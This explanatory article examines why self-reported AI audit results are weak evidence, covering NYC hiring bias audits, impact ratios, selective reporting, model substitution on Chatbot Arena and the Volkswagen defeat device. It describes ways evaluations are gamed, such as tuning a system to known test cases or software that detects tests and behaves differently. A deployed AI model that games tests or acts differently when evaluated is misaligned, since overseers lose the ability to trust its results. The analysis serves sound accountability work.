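# Reproducible AI audits: why self-reported test results are weak evidence and what published code and data would add

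## What is a technical audit of an AI system, and what does reproducing one involve?

An audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system checks the system, or the organisation that builds or uses it, against a standard set beforehand. Employers publish audits that report whether hiring software passes men and women at similar rates. Chatbot developers publish test results on how often their models refuse dangerous requests. Readers usually see a few figures in a table, and in many cases the firm that owns the system also ran the test. Reproducing an audit means repeating some or all of the work behind those figures to see whether it gives the same results.

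The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a think-tank paper, found no settled understanding of the word "audit". In a law, it may mean a firm's assessment of itself or a rigorous review by independent outsiders who can see the data. A *technical audit* is a structured test of how an AI system behaves. The auditor gives the system inputs, records the outputs and compares them with a benchmark or a legal standard. A process review instead examines the firm's policies and procedures. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) notes that certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is based on organisational controls such as accountability and documentation, so it is a form of process review.

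*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes reviews of governance processes as the cheapest kind of audit and says their findings stay valid for longer because decision-making structures seldom change. But these reviews rely mainly on interviews, documents and walkthroughs, and the paper warns that they can become disconnected from how the systems actually work. For example, a firm may have a sound policy on fairness testing even though its hiring tool fails the test.

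In practice the two overlap, because meeting a legal requirement often takes technical evidence. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which covers automated hiring tools, defines a "bias audit" as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor. The audit must include a test for disparate impact, meaning worse outcomes for some groups defined by sex, race or ethnicity.

### Who runs the test, and with what access

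A firm can test its own AI system or pay a contractor to do so, and outsiders can test it without being asked. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls these first-party, second-party and third-party audits, and reserves the last term for audits by organisations that have no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts regulators, journalists and non-profits as third parties if the firm has not hired them. However, *Outsider Oversight* (2022) points out that some people would call a paid consultant's work a "third party" audit, although the payment may disqualify it as external oversight. Knowing who chose and paid the auditor is therefore more informative than knowing the label.

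HireVue, which sells AI hiring software, marketed its product as having passed a civil rights audit by a contractor. Critics questioned the auditors' independence and the audit's scope, and the German Marshall Fund adds that readers had to sign a nondisclosure agreement to see the result. New York's definition of independence would not settle every such dispute. *The Rules of the City of New York* disqualify an auditor who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who has an employment relationship with the employer or vendor during the audit, or who has a significant financial interest in either. The rules do not list the audit fee as a disqualifying interest, so a paid contractor can apparently qualify.

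A *self-reported result* is a test result that a firm publishes about its own system and that no outside party has produced or repeated. It may well be correct, since in-house testers often know the system best and can examine it before release, but readers have only the firm's word for it.

What an auditor can find also depends on their access to the system. The usual terms for types of access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). With "black-box" access, the auditor can only submit inputs and read outputs. "White-box" access includes access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, which lets the auditor study its inner workings or retrain it to look for dormant abilities. "Outside-the-box" access means access to documents such as source code, training data, methods and the developer's own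 test findings.

Reports often don't specify which of these the auditor had. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average score for describing access and resources was 0.35.

### Two published figures

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and that a hiring tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%. The *impact ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group:

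impact ratio for women = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8

The *four-fifths rule* is a US rule of thumb for judging whether an impact ratio indicates adverse impact. It comes from 1978 guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) applies in enforcing federal law on job discrimination. Under the EEOC's *29 CFR § 1607.4* (2024), agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact and a ratio above 0.8 as no such evidence. The ratio in the example is exactly 0.8, so it falls in neither category. Selecting one fewer woman would lower it to 0.78, and selecting one more would raise it to 0.82.

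The guidelines warn against reading too much into results from small numbers of people. With 100 people in each group, a gap at least this wide would occur about 15 times in 100 even if the tool favoured neither sex, by a standard significance test. The guidelines also allow a smaller gap to count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant.

The rule's official standing is now in doubt. A Justice Department opinion of June 2026 found the guidelines' approach to disparate impact inconsistent with Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, and the federal personnel office has since removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the EEOC expected to rescind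 the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Liability for disparate impact under Title VII does not depend on the guidelines, however, and New York City defines the impact ratio in its own rules.

For example, a developer might say that its chatbot refuses 90% of 500 harmful requests. This means the chatbot refused 450 and replied in some other way to the other 50.

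### From the system to the published table

Each of these figures is the last link in a chain, and an error anywhere along it can leave the table looking perfectly normal.

The chain starts with the *system version*. A vendor may test its hiring tool in spring and sell a revised one by autumn. The system also includes more than the model. A chatbot may have a filter that blocks some requests before the model receives them, so tests with the filter on and off measure different things. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) stresses that failures can come from these other parts, or from the way the parts fit together. Published code does not fully solve the problem. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), outsiders cannot confirm that disclosed code is the code that runs, and the code that very large online platforms share routinely lacks the configurations and tuning procedures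 that determine how the live system behaves.

The *test data* are the 200 applications or the 500 requests. The applicants may differ from those the employer sees. The requests may have been in the chatbot's training data, a problem called *contamination*, which can raise the chatbot's score without improving the ability being tested. Sometimes it is unclear which data the testers used. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues tried to reproduce 30 highly cited AI papers. One obstacle, which they met five times, was a mismatch between the dataset a paper specified and the version online.

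The *test harness* is the software that feeds test items to a model, collects its answers and scores them. Its *settings* include the instructions that precede each request and the amount of randomness in the replies. Small differences in the harness or its settings can change the results considerably. *A Code-Level Audit of X* summarises research on recommender systems showing that results shift materially with the choice of third-party software used to run the same comparison method. In four cases, Gundersen and colleagues found no record of the random seeds, the starting values that make a computer's random choices repeatable.

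The *raw outputs* are the system's unprocessed answers. A program may lose, cut short or overwrite some of them. If a request times out and the harness stores an empty reply, a poorly written scoring program may count the blank as a refusal.

*Scoring* turns answers into counts. Someone has to decide whether a chatbot has refused when it apologises and then supplies half of what the user wanted. Developers may give that job to a second AI model, which raises the question in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* of who audits the auditor. In hiring, the formula can vary too. New York's rules also recognise an impact ratio based on scoring rates, meaning the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Suppose the tool ranks all 200 applicants, with the 50 men and 40 women it advanced in the top 90 and five men and five women in the next ten. Then 55 men and 45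 women score above the median, and the ratio is 0.82 instead of 0.8.

*Exclusions* are the records that the auditor leaves out. If ten of the rejected women had incomplete applications and the auditor drops them, the women's selection rate becomes 40 out of 90 and the impact ratio rises to 0.89. The auditor may have a good reason to drop them, but a reader who sees only the ratio cannot judge that reason. If a firm chooses what to exclude by looking at the results, it is reporting selectively.

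The last step is publishing the results in a table, where a typing error or rounding can misstate them. For example, a ratio of 0.796 is below the four-fifths threshold, but appears to meet it when rounded to 0.80.

An audit can find several discrepancies in one project. The *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) examined a benchmark for AI models that interpret medical scans. The benchmark's prompts, images, patient group, outputs, annotations, analysis and public release all differed from what had been reported. The paper withdrew every claim about clinical performance and safety, along with the ranking of the models.

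### Recomputation, re-run and replication

An outsider can repeat an audit in three ways, depending on where they start. *Recomputation* means recalculating the published figures from the released records of a test. A *re-run* means running the same test again on the same system with the same code, data and settings. *Replication* means testing the same claim with new data or an independently written test.

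Writers define reproducibility and related terms differently. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) defines "reproducibility" as a different team getting the same results with the original code and data, and uses "replicability" when the code, the data or both are different. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, once used the two terms the other way round and later swapped them, according to *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023). *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (2023) lists "recomputation" as a synonym for reproducibility that some authors prefer. Because usage varies, readers of an audit that a firm calls "reproducible" may need to ask what an outsider could repeat.

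| Error | Recomputation | Re-run | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip in arithmetic or copying | Catches it | Catches it | Shows a gap, without the cause |
| Unreported exclusions | Catches them if the records are complete | Catches them if all outputs are kept | Shows a gap, without the cause |
| Faulty scoring | Catches it if raw outputs are available for fresh scoring | Repeats it | Can catch it if the new scoring is independent |
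| Records that the system never produced | Misses them | Can catch them | May hint at them |
| Wrong system version | Misses it | Can catch it if the stated version is still available | May hint at it |
| Contaminated or unrepresentative test items | Misses them | Repeats them | Can catch them with new items |

Recomputation is the easiest of the three because it needs no access to the system. Anyone with a spreadsheet can check the reported 0.8 using 200 rows that show each applicant's sex and the tool's decision. But invented rows would also pass this check if they produced the same figure.

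A re-run requires the system itself and an *audit package*: the code, data, settings, raw outputs and version identifiers that an outsider needs to repeat an audit. The re-run need not give the same numbers. Gundersen and colleagues class a repeated experiment as identical, consistent or failed, where "consistent" means that the numbers differ but support the same conclusion. For the chatbot, 447 refusals instead of 450 would hardly matter, but for the hiring tool, 39 women instead of 40 would put the ratio below the four-fifths line, so one person could decide whether the re-run counts as consistent. A failed re-run is by itself weak evidence of misconduct, since the vendor may have updated the system in the meantime.

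Comparing only the final figures can also miss an invalid reproduction. *ReproBridge* (2026) used AI models to reproduce published machine-learning results, then had a separate AI auditor inspect the attempts whose numbers matched the originals. The auditor rejected some of these matches as invalid. In one timing task, the reproduced reports gave projections instead of measured durations, so a measured time of 32.5 seconds was reported as 206 seconds.

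Replication is the broadest check, but it gives the least specific answer. If a university team writes 500 new harmful requests and the chatbot refuses 70% of them, the original items may have been contaminated, or the new ones may be harder. Even a successful replication does not show that the firm ran its test honestly, because a made-up figure can happen to be close to the truth.

### Reproducible results that measure the wrong thing

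None of these methods can turn a poor measure into a good one. *A Code-Level Audit of X* cites a study of neural-network recommender systems published at prestigious conferences between 2015 and 2018. The researchers managed to reproduce 12 of the published methods, and conceptually simple alternatives outperformed 11 of them. Comparisons with weak competitors had made the reproducible methods look better than they were.

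For hiring tools, the EEOC guidelines separate impact from *validity*, which can mean whether a selection procedure predicts job performance. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would have an impact ratio close to 1 over a large enough sample but would be useless for finding good employees. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased. A developer who knows the test cases can also adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the flaw.

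The chatbot's 90% score has similar limits. A model that refused every request, harmful or not, would score 100%. If all 500 requests state their purpose openly, even a flawless re-run provides little evidence of how the chatbot responds when users disguise their purpose.

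## How could a firm forge or select its own test results, and what would expose it?

Honest mistakes can make a system look better or worse than it is, but a firm that wants a good result can ensure the error is in its favor. It can invent the figures, test a different system from the one it releases (*substitution*), or run real tests on the real system and publish only the flattering results (*selective reporting*).

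There is little public evidence that AI firms have invented test results outright. One case of substitution is well documented, and researchers have counted dozens of private model versions that developers tested before a launch.

### Invented figures

A made-up figure may fail a simple arithmetic check. Suppose a developer reports that its chatbot refused 90.3% of 500 harmful requests. No whole number of refusals gives that percentage, since 451 would be 90.2% and 452 would be 90.4%. The developer may have averaged several runs, so the mismatch is only a reason to ask for the counts.

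If a firm claims to have tested a chatbot with 500 requests, asking for the raw outputs makes forgery harder, because the firm must then supply 500 replies that read like the chatbot's own. Anyone with access to the chatbot can also send the same requests and compare the replies. For a hiring tool, a regulator can check the rows of data the firm releases against the employer's application records.

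In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) consider widespread intentional misconduct in AI testing hard or even impossible to prove. They give two cases as warning signals, Meta's Llama 4 and FrontierMath, neither of which involves an invented score. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that OpenAI used to advertise its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI had paid for the problem set and agreed with Epoch AI, which created it, to keep the partnership secret until o3's release. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems, so readers had reason to ask whether o3's training data included them.

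### Testing a different system from the one released

The car industry has a much better documented case of substitution. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. The software recognised the published pattern of speeds that cars followed on rollers in the laboratory. Cars met the limit for nitrogen oxides during the test, but on the road the software cut back the emission controls and they emitted up to 40 times the limit.

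Volkswagen's cars ran in one mode during laboratory tests and another on the road, so an inspector who bought one from a dealer and repeated the official test would have seen it pass. In AI audit terms, a re-run would have confirmed Volkswagen's result, and it took a replication under different conditions to contradict it. Engineers at West Virginia University did that by measuring emissions on the road. They found that one vehicle exceeded the standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

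The discrepancy did not settle the matter, because for more than 18 months Volkswagen employees gave regulators test results and presentations that pointed to innocent mechanical faults. Anyone who finds a gap between a firm's published AI result and their own can likewise expect the firm to offer explanations that an outsider can't easily rule out.

The best-known AI case concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site uses these votes to score and rank the models. In April 2025 Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download, and advertised a score of 1417 on the site. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) attributes that score to an "experimental chat version", which was different from the model people could download.

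LMArena, which runs the site and now calls itself Arena, said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental model was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The experimental version had ranked second, or fifth after an adjustment for length and formatting. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. The Decoder cautions that score differences between models on the site are often marginal, so the fall in rank may exaggerate the fall in quality.

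Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained its models on test sets. He attributed the uneven quality that users reported to services that were still adjusting their set-ups. His response addresses the allegation of contamination but not the substitution, which Meta had disclosed in its launch post in three words that readers could easily miss.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found a start-up, later went further. He told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. If so, every row in a results table could be true of some model even though no single model achieved them all. Branford and Kraft treat the remark as an admission of manipulation, but it is weaker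 than that. LeCun was a senior insider, but he apparently did not witness the tests, since he has also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama.

Arena has since tightened its rules. Under its April 30, 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers who want a score from early-access testing published at launch must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they intend to release. Arena removes the model from its ranking if the two turn out to differ. The policy still let developers choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, when Arena tested a public model. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, omits the sentence allowing this.

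A written promise makes substitution a clear breach, but someone still has to detect it. If the model is downloadable, anyone can run the released version and compare its answers with the reported ones. Outsiders need some other proof of which version produced the answers when the model stays on the developer's servers.

### When false reporting pays

A firm that cared only about money would publish a false result when

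gain > probability of detection × penalty

Suppose a vendor expects an extra $2 million in sales if its hiring tool appears to pass a bias test. If customers and regulators found out the result was false, refunds, fines and lost business would cost the vendor $10 million. The vendor can therefore expect to profit from cheating if the chance of detection is below 20%.

Reproducible audits can deter forgery by making exposure more likely. Suppose a vendor gains $2 million from forging its results and loses $10 million if exposed. If it publishes only a summary table, and readers would expose a false one 5% of the time, the expected penalty is $0.5 million and cheating gains $1.5 million on average. Suppose instead that the vendor must release a full audit package, outsiders check one package in three, and a check exposes a forgery nine times in ten. The probability of exposure rises to 30%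 and the expected penalty to $3 million, so cheating loses $1 million on average. Releasing the package deters forgery only if outsiders check often enough. If they checked only one package in ten, the probability would be 9% and cheating would again be profitable.

Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in its plea and civil agreements of January 2017, on top of US settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion the year before. The total of $20 billion is about $34,000 for each of the 590,000 vehicles. If managers had put the chance of exposure at 10%, the expected cost would have been $3,400 a vehicle, and the fraud would have looked profitable if it gained the company more than that on each one.

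Detection was cheap by comparison. The outside study had a project award of about $69,387, according to a conference presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The regulators' later work would add to that figure, but the gap would still be very large. The researchers kept costs low because they could drive the cars on public roads and measure the exhaust without Volkswagen's help. Outsiders can often test a public chatbot without the developer's help, but they usually cannot do so with a hiring tool that only employers can use.

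The condition simplifies by treating the firm as one calculating person, whereas an employee may earn credit for a launch and leave before anyone discovers the problem. It also assumes that there is a penalty. Selective reporting often breaks no rule, and if the penalty is zero, the expected penalty stays zero however likely detection becomes. Disclosure can then work only by reducing the gain, because customers who know that a figure is the best of ten will give it less weight.

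### How selection turns a failing result into a passing one

A hypothetical hiring tool would select 40% of men and 30% of women from an unlimited pool of applicants. Its true impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold. The vendor tests it on 200 men and 200 women.

The sample ratio reaches 0.8 when the women's selection rate is at least 0.8 times the men's. On average, the women's rate falls short of that mark by 0.32 − 0.30 = 0.02. But the shortfall varies from sample to sample, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) of

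√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.8² × 0.40 × 0.60 / 200) ≈ 0.043

The true ratio is therefore less than half a standard error below the threshold, so a vendor that runs one honest test has about a 32% chance of publishing a ratio that appears to meet the rule. A vendor that draws several independent samples and publishes the best one has a much higher chance.

| Independent samples drawn | Chance that the best shows a ratio of 0.8 or more |
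|---|---|
| 1 | 32% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 5 | 85% |
| 10 | 98% |

Larger samples reduce the problem but do not remove it. With 2,000 people in each group, a single sample would show 0.8 or more about 7% of the time, and the best of ten samples would do so about half the time.

These figures assume a new set of applicants for each try. Ten analyses of the same 400 people, with different exclusions or scoring rules, would overlap and so give the vendor fewer than ten independent chances at a favorable result. But a vendor can also choose among time periods, job types and demographic groupings, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

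The same thing happens when a developer selects among versions of a model. If 27 versions are equally good and their test errors are independent, the highest score will be about two standard errors too high on average. For a chatbot that truly refuses 90% of harmful requests, a test of 500 requests has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The highest-scoring of 27 such versions, each tested on its own 500 requests, would typically score nearly 93%.

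### The dispute over private testing before Llama 4

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena using records of about two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected random contests between January and March 2025, found models competing under private aliases, and traced them to their developers. Meta had 27 such models on the main board in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's board for image tasks. Google had ten, and they found none from academic laboratories.

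Singh and colleagues could count the private models but could not see their final scores, so their data show that Meta had the opportunity to pick the best of many, but not how it chose. They used a simulation and an experiment to estimate how much such a choice could help.

The simulation created families of models with an average score of 1200 and recorded the best score as the number of private entries grew. The paper gives two figures for the gain, about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from 20 variants in another. In the experiment, the team entered two identical copies of one of its own models without telling the site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

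Most of the team worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site. They disclose this and say the study grew out of that experience. They asked the site to ban withdrawing scores, so that every result, including those of private variants, would be permanently public. They also proposed a published cap on private entries, such as three at a time.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the paper's numbers and its account of LMArena's policy. LMArena points out that the simulated gain depends on how much the simulated models vary, which Singh and colleagues chose. By its own analysis, 50 private tests add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the effect shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It notes that the two identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error. It also says that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024,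 that any provider could use private testing, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models before release.

LMArena is right about the identical copies. Singh and colleagues report margins of about 20 points either way for each score, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. But this does not rebut their argument, because a developer who enters several versions and keeps the best is exploiting chance variation. If those margins are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points too high, which is closer to LMArena's figure of 11 than to 100. A gain of 100 points would require versions that really differ in how much voters like them.

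If a developer tries 27 versions, finds one that voters really prefer and releases it, the higher score is mostly accurate, and LMArena argues that it is good to help developers find their best model. The part of the score that comes from luck will fade as the released model collects new votes. Neither defence works if the developer releases a different version, so substitution and selection together mislead more than either does alone.

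In its first public reply, LMArena said it publishes only the score of the model that a provider releases. Willison, who writes a blog about AI, was disappointed that the reply did not address what interested him most, which was that providers could submit dozens of models and quietly drop all but the top scorer. He added that the public could have learned something from the hidden scores about how well those companies build models.

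The site has adopted part of the remedy. LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional if the provider had tested more than ten models in parallel before release. Arena's current policy goes further by marking any score based on votes from before the public release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Once testing of a public model has begun, Arena will not stop it or withhold the score. Providers may still test several unreleased variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model, and the policy does not require anyone to publish how many they tried.

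### How much can an outsider correct for hidden tries?

Readers who knew the number of private versions could in principle demand a larger lead before believing a ranking, but Yang and Chen (2026) show in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that they would also need to know how similar the versions are. Versions of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, so 27 of them offer fewer chances of a lucky score than 27 unrelated models would. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 versions would call for the same safety margin as 5 to 19 independent tries, depending on how similar they are.

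The similarity between versions is hard to measure even when every version is available. In one family of five models, Yang and Chen found a correlation between versions of 0.90 when they pooled all the test questions, but 0.46 when they used the averaged score that would decide the ranking. That score gave equal weight to two benchmarks of very different size. The smaller had only 1,319 questions, which made it noisier, and it accounted for 91% of the chance variation in the result. The correlation rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated whole subjects in the larger benchmark, rather than individual questions, as the units that vary by chance.

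Since outsiders cannot observe the hidden versions, Yang and Chen asked how many hidden tries a published lead could withstand at each assumed level of similarity. They examined 394 cases on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on fixed sets of questions, where a model ranked just above one from another provider. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to count as statistical evidence even if nobody had selected anything, so the main problem in those cases is ordinary noise rather than hidden selection.

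Hidden tries mattered for the few larger leads. The top-ranked model's lead would withstand 13 to 17 hidden versions at the lower levels of similarity that Yang and Chen tried, but not 27. On a newer edition of the leaderboard, one lead survived every adjustment. Yang and Chen stress that a lead that fails the test is no evidence that the provider ran private tests. They took the number 27 from Chatbot Arena and do not know how many versions anyone tried for the boards they examined. Their method also assumes that the provider fixed its candidates in advance, so it does not cover a developer who uses each score to build the next version.

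### Why one run's files do not reveal the others

The vendor that drew ten samples and kept the best could publish the full audit package for that sample, with an impact ratio of 0.83. An outsider who recomputed the figure, or re-ran the tool on the same applicants with the same settings, would also get 0.83, because every row is authentic and the code is correct. Neither check would reveal the other nine runs, which the vendor left out of the package.

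Records missing from a run are easier to spot than a missing run. Applicant numbers may skip from 112 to 118, or the total may not match the employer's count. If the vendor leaves out a whole run, the files from the run it kept may show no sign of it.

Replication can correct a reader's view of the tool. A new sample of the same size would show a ratio below 0.8 about 68% of the time. But the same would happen to an honest vendor that ran a single test and got lucky, so a failed replication gives readers reason to trust the figure less but is not evidence that the vendor selected it.

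Any traces of the other runs will be outside the package, for instance in computing bills, the model host's server logs or a testing service's records. Singh and colleagues could find Meta's private variants because Meta had entered them on a website it didn't run. If Meta had run the comparisons on its own machines with paid raters, outsiders would probably have had no way to count the variants.

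Publishing the discarded runs along with the best one would usually give readers the right answer, whereas the best one alone almost always misleads. Together, the vendor's ten samples contain 2,000 men and 2,000 women, and the pooled ratio would fall below 0.8 about 93% of the time.

### Registration and complete run logs

Registering a test means recording its plan in a dated public place before running it. For a hiring tool, a useful entry would name the version, the period the applicants will come from, the groups, the formula for the ratio, the permitted exclusions and the sample size. The vendor would also commit to publishing on a set date, whatever the result. Readers could then look for registered tests that never appeared and for published tests that departed from the plan.

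Medicine has long dealt with selective reporting of results. Companies seeking approval for a drug in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about their trials, so the agency has a list that can be compared with what medical journals publish. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) made that comparison for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published all but one of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published in a journal, 11 were published in a form that Turner and colleagues thought conveyed a positive outcome, and three were published in line with the FDA's judgment.

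In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive, but the FDA counted only 38 of 74 (51%) as positive. The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did.

The agency's list made omitted trials visible once somebody compared it with the published ones, but it did not stop companies and researchers from leaving trials out. The 11 recast trials suggest that registering a test's existence isn't enough, because a firm can publish the test and change what counts as success. An AI register would also need to fix the main measure in advance and give firms a reason to use it. Drug companies had to report to the FDA to get their products approved, while a vendor that registers voluntarily can leave its riskier tests off the list.

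A common objection to registering tests in advance is that a firm can test first and register afterwards. This objection is stronger for AI than for medicine, because a firm can test a chatbot overnight without anyone outside knowing, while a drug trial needs clinics, patients and months of work, so many people know about it.

How much this undermines registration depends on where the test data come from. If the vendor can register a test on applicants it already has, it can search for a lucky sample and register that sample, already knowing the result. Earlier lucky results don't help the vendor if the registered test must use people who apply after the registration date. Even if it has seen ten passing results in private, the new sample still has only a 32% chance of showing 0.8 or more. For leaderboards, Yang and Chen similarly suggest confirming the chosen model on independent data.

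Private testing still gives the firm two advantages. It can learn which version performs best, which is harmless if it sells that version. It can also learn which measure or group of applicants makes the tool look good and register only that. Using new data doesn't stop the firm from designing an easy test, so someone other than the firm has to choose the measure.

A complete run log records every run of the test harness, including runs that the tester stopped early, with the date, system version, settings and result. If the firm keeps the log itself, it can leave runs out. Yang and Chen make the same point about leaderboards, where a provider's statement of how many candidates it had does not prove that it settled on them before seeing any scores.

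A log is more convincing if an outsider creates it as part of running the test. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes something like a supervised exam for AI models. Every model would run in the same sealed environment, which would record all inputs and outputs and sign the record so that later changes could be detected. The question writers would publish a *hash* of the questions beforehand, which is a short code calculated from a file. Because changing the file changes the code, they could reveal the questions later and prove that these were the originals. The log would still miss practice runs outside the sealed environment, so the paper also proposes keeping the questions secret until the exam and replacing some of them each round.

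Full logs also have drawbacks. Developers test constantly while building a system, and a public entry for each test would make the important results hard to find and reveal unreleased products. Singh and colleagues accept that anonymous testing before a release has good reasons behind it. One workable compromise would be to let firms keep development tests private but require them to log any test whose result they intend to advertise and publish the log at launch.

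### Fixing when a test ends

A vendor can also select within a single test by choosing when to stop. Suppose the same hiring tool has a true ratio of 0.75, and the vendor plans to test 200 people in each group but checks the result after the first 100. If the ratio is already 0.8 or more, the vendor stops and publishes. Otherwise it continues to 200. That one early check raises the chance of a passing result from 32% to about 46%, and more checks would raise it further. If the vendor stopped early, the released records would look like those of a test planned for 100 people in each group.

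A stopping rule in the registered plan guards against a vendor ending a test once the results look good. If the vendor commits to 200 people per group, it has to explain a result based on 100. But the rule can be too rigid. Testers may find a serious fault after 30 cases and see no point in paying for 170 more, or they may want to follow up a weakness that the plan didn't anticipate.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that with a standard significance test, someone who keeps checking as the data come in is certain to get a "significant" result eventually, even when there is nothing to find. Their alternative works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets against a hypothesis, for example that the system has a weak spot which the auditor's search will find. If the hypothesis is true, no betting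 strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore stop at any point, or choose the next case based on the last one, without losing that guarantee. In their experiments, some audits reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations.

The method has a narrower purpose than a bias audit. It looks for groups of cases where the system performs badly. Because the auditor seeks out hard cases, the results don't measure average performance. A pass is also weak evidence if the auditor is bad at finding faults.

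An audit's error rate also doesn't account for other audits that the firm leaves unpublished. If a firm commissioned ten independent audits of a faulty system, each with a 5% chance of wrongly passing it, the chance of at least one pass would be about 40%. A reader shown only a passing audit would need to know about the other nine to judge the result.

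## What can a reader check in published hiring bias audits?

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, so the audits posted there are the best evidence of what outsiders can check. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

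The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its detailed rule took effect on July 5, 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. The City of New York requires the summary to give the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, selection or scoring rate, and impact ratio for each category. It must also state how many people the audit left out because their sex or race was unknown. Employers do not have to release the applicants' records, the auditor's code or the tool's version number.

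The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. In practice, each employer decides whether the law covers its tool.

### Checking the tables

Because the summary includes counts, a reader can recompute the ratios. The city's rule contains sample tables with invented figures. In the table for sex, the tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women. Dividing the women's selection rate by the men's gives the stated ratio of 0.979.

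The table for race and ethnicity has a mistake. It shows 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants selected, for a ratio of 0.97. A third table, which splits each group by sex, shows 90 of 205 Hispanic men and 82 of 190 Hispanic women selected, or 172 of 395 in total. The race table has 32 more selections but only 13 more applicants, which is impossible. With the smaller totals, the ratio is 0.84.

When a group is small, one more selection can change its ratio a lot. The only ratio below 0.8 in the same tables is 0.789, for Native American women, of whom the tool selects seven out of 17. Selecting one more would raise the ratio to 0.90. An auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the omission and still report the group's size and rate. A reader can then calculate the missing ratio and see how few people it describes.

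### What 116 published audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to find every audit published under the law from July 2023 to early November 2024. They knew of no public list kept by the city, so they searched employers' careers pages, job descriptions and privacy policies, used search engines, and checked auditors' websites for other clients. The search took hundreds of hours and turned up 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit.

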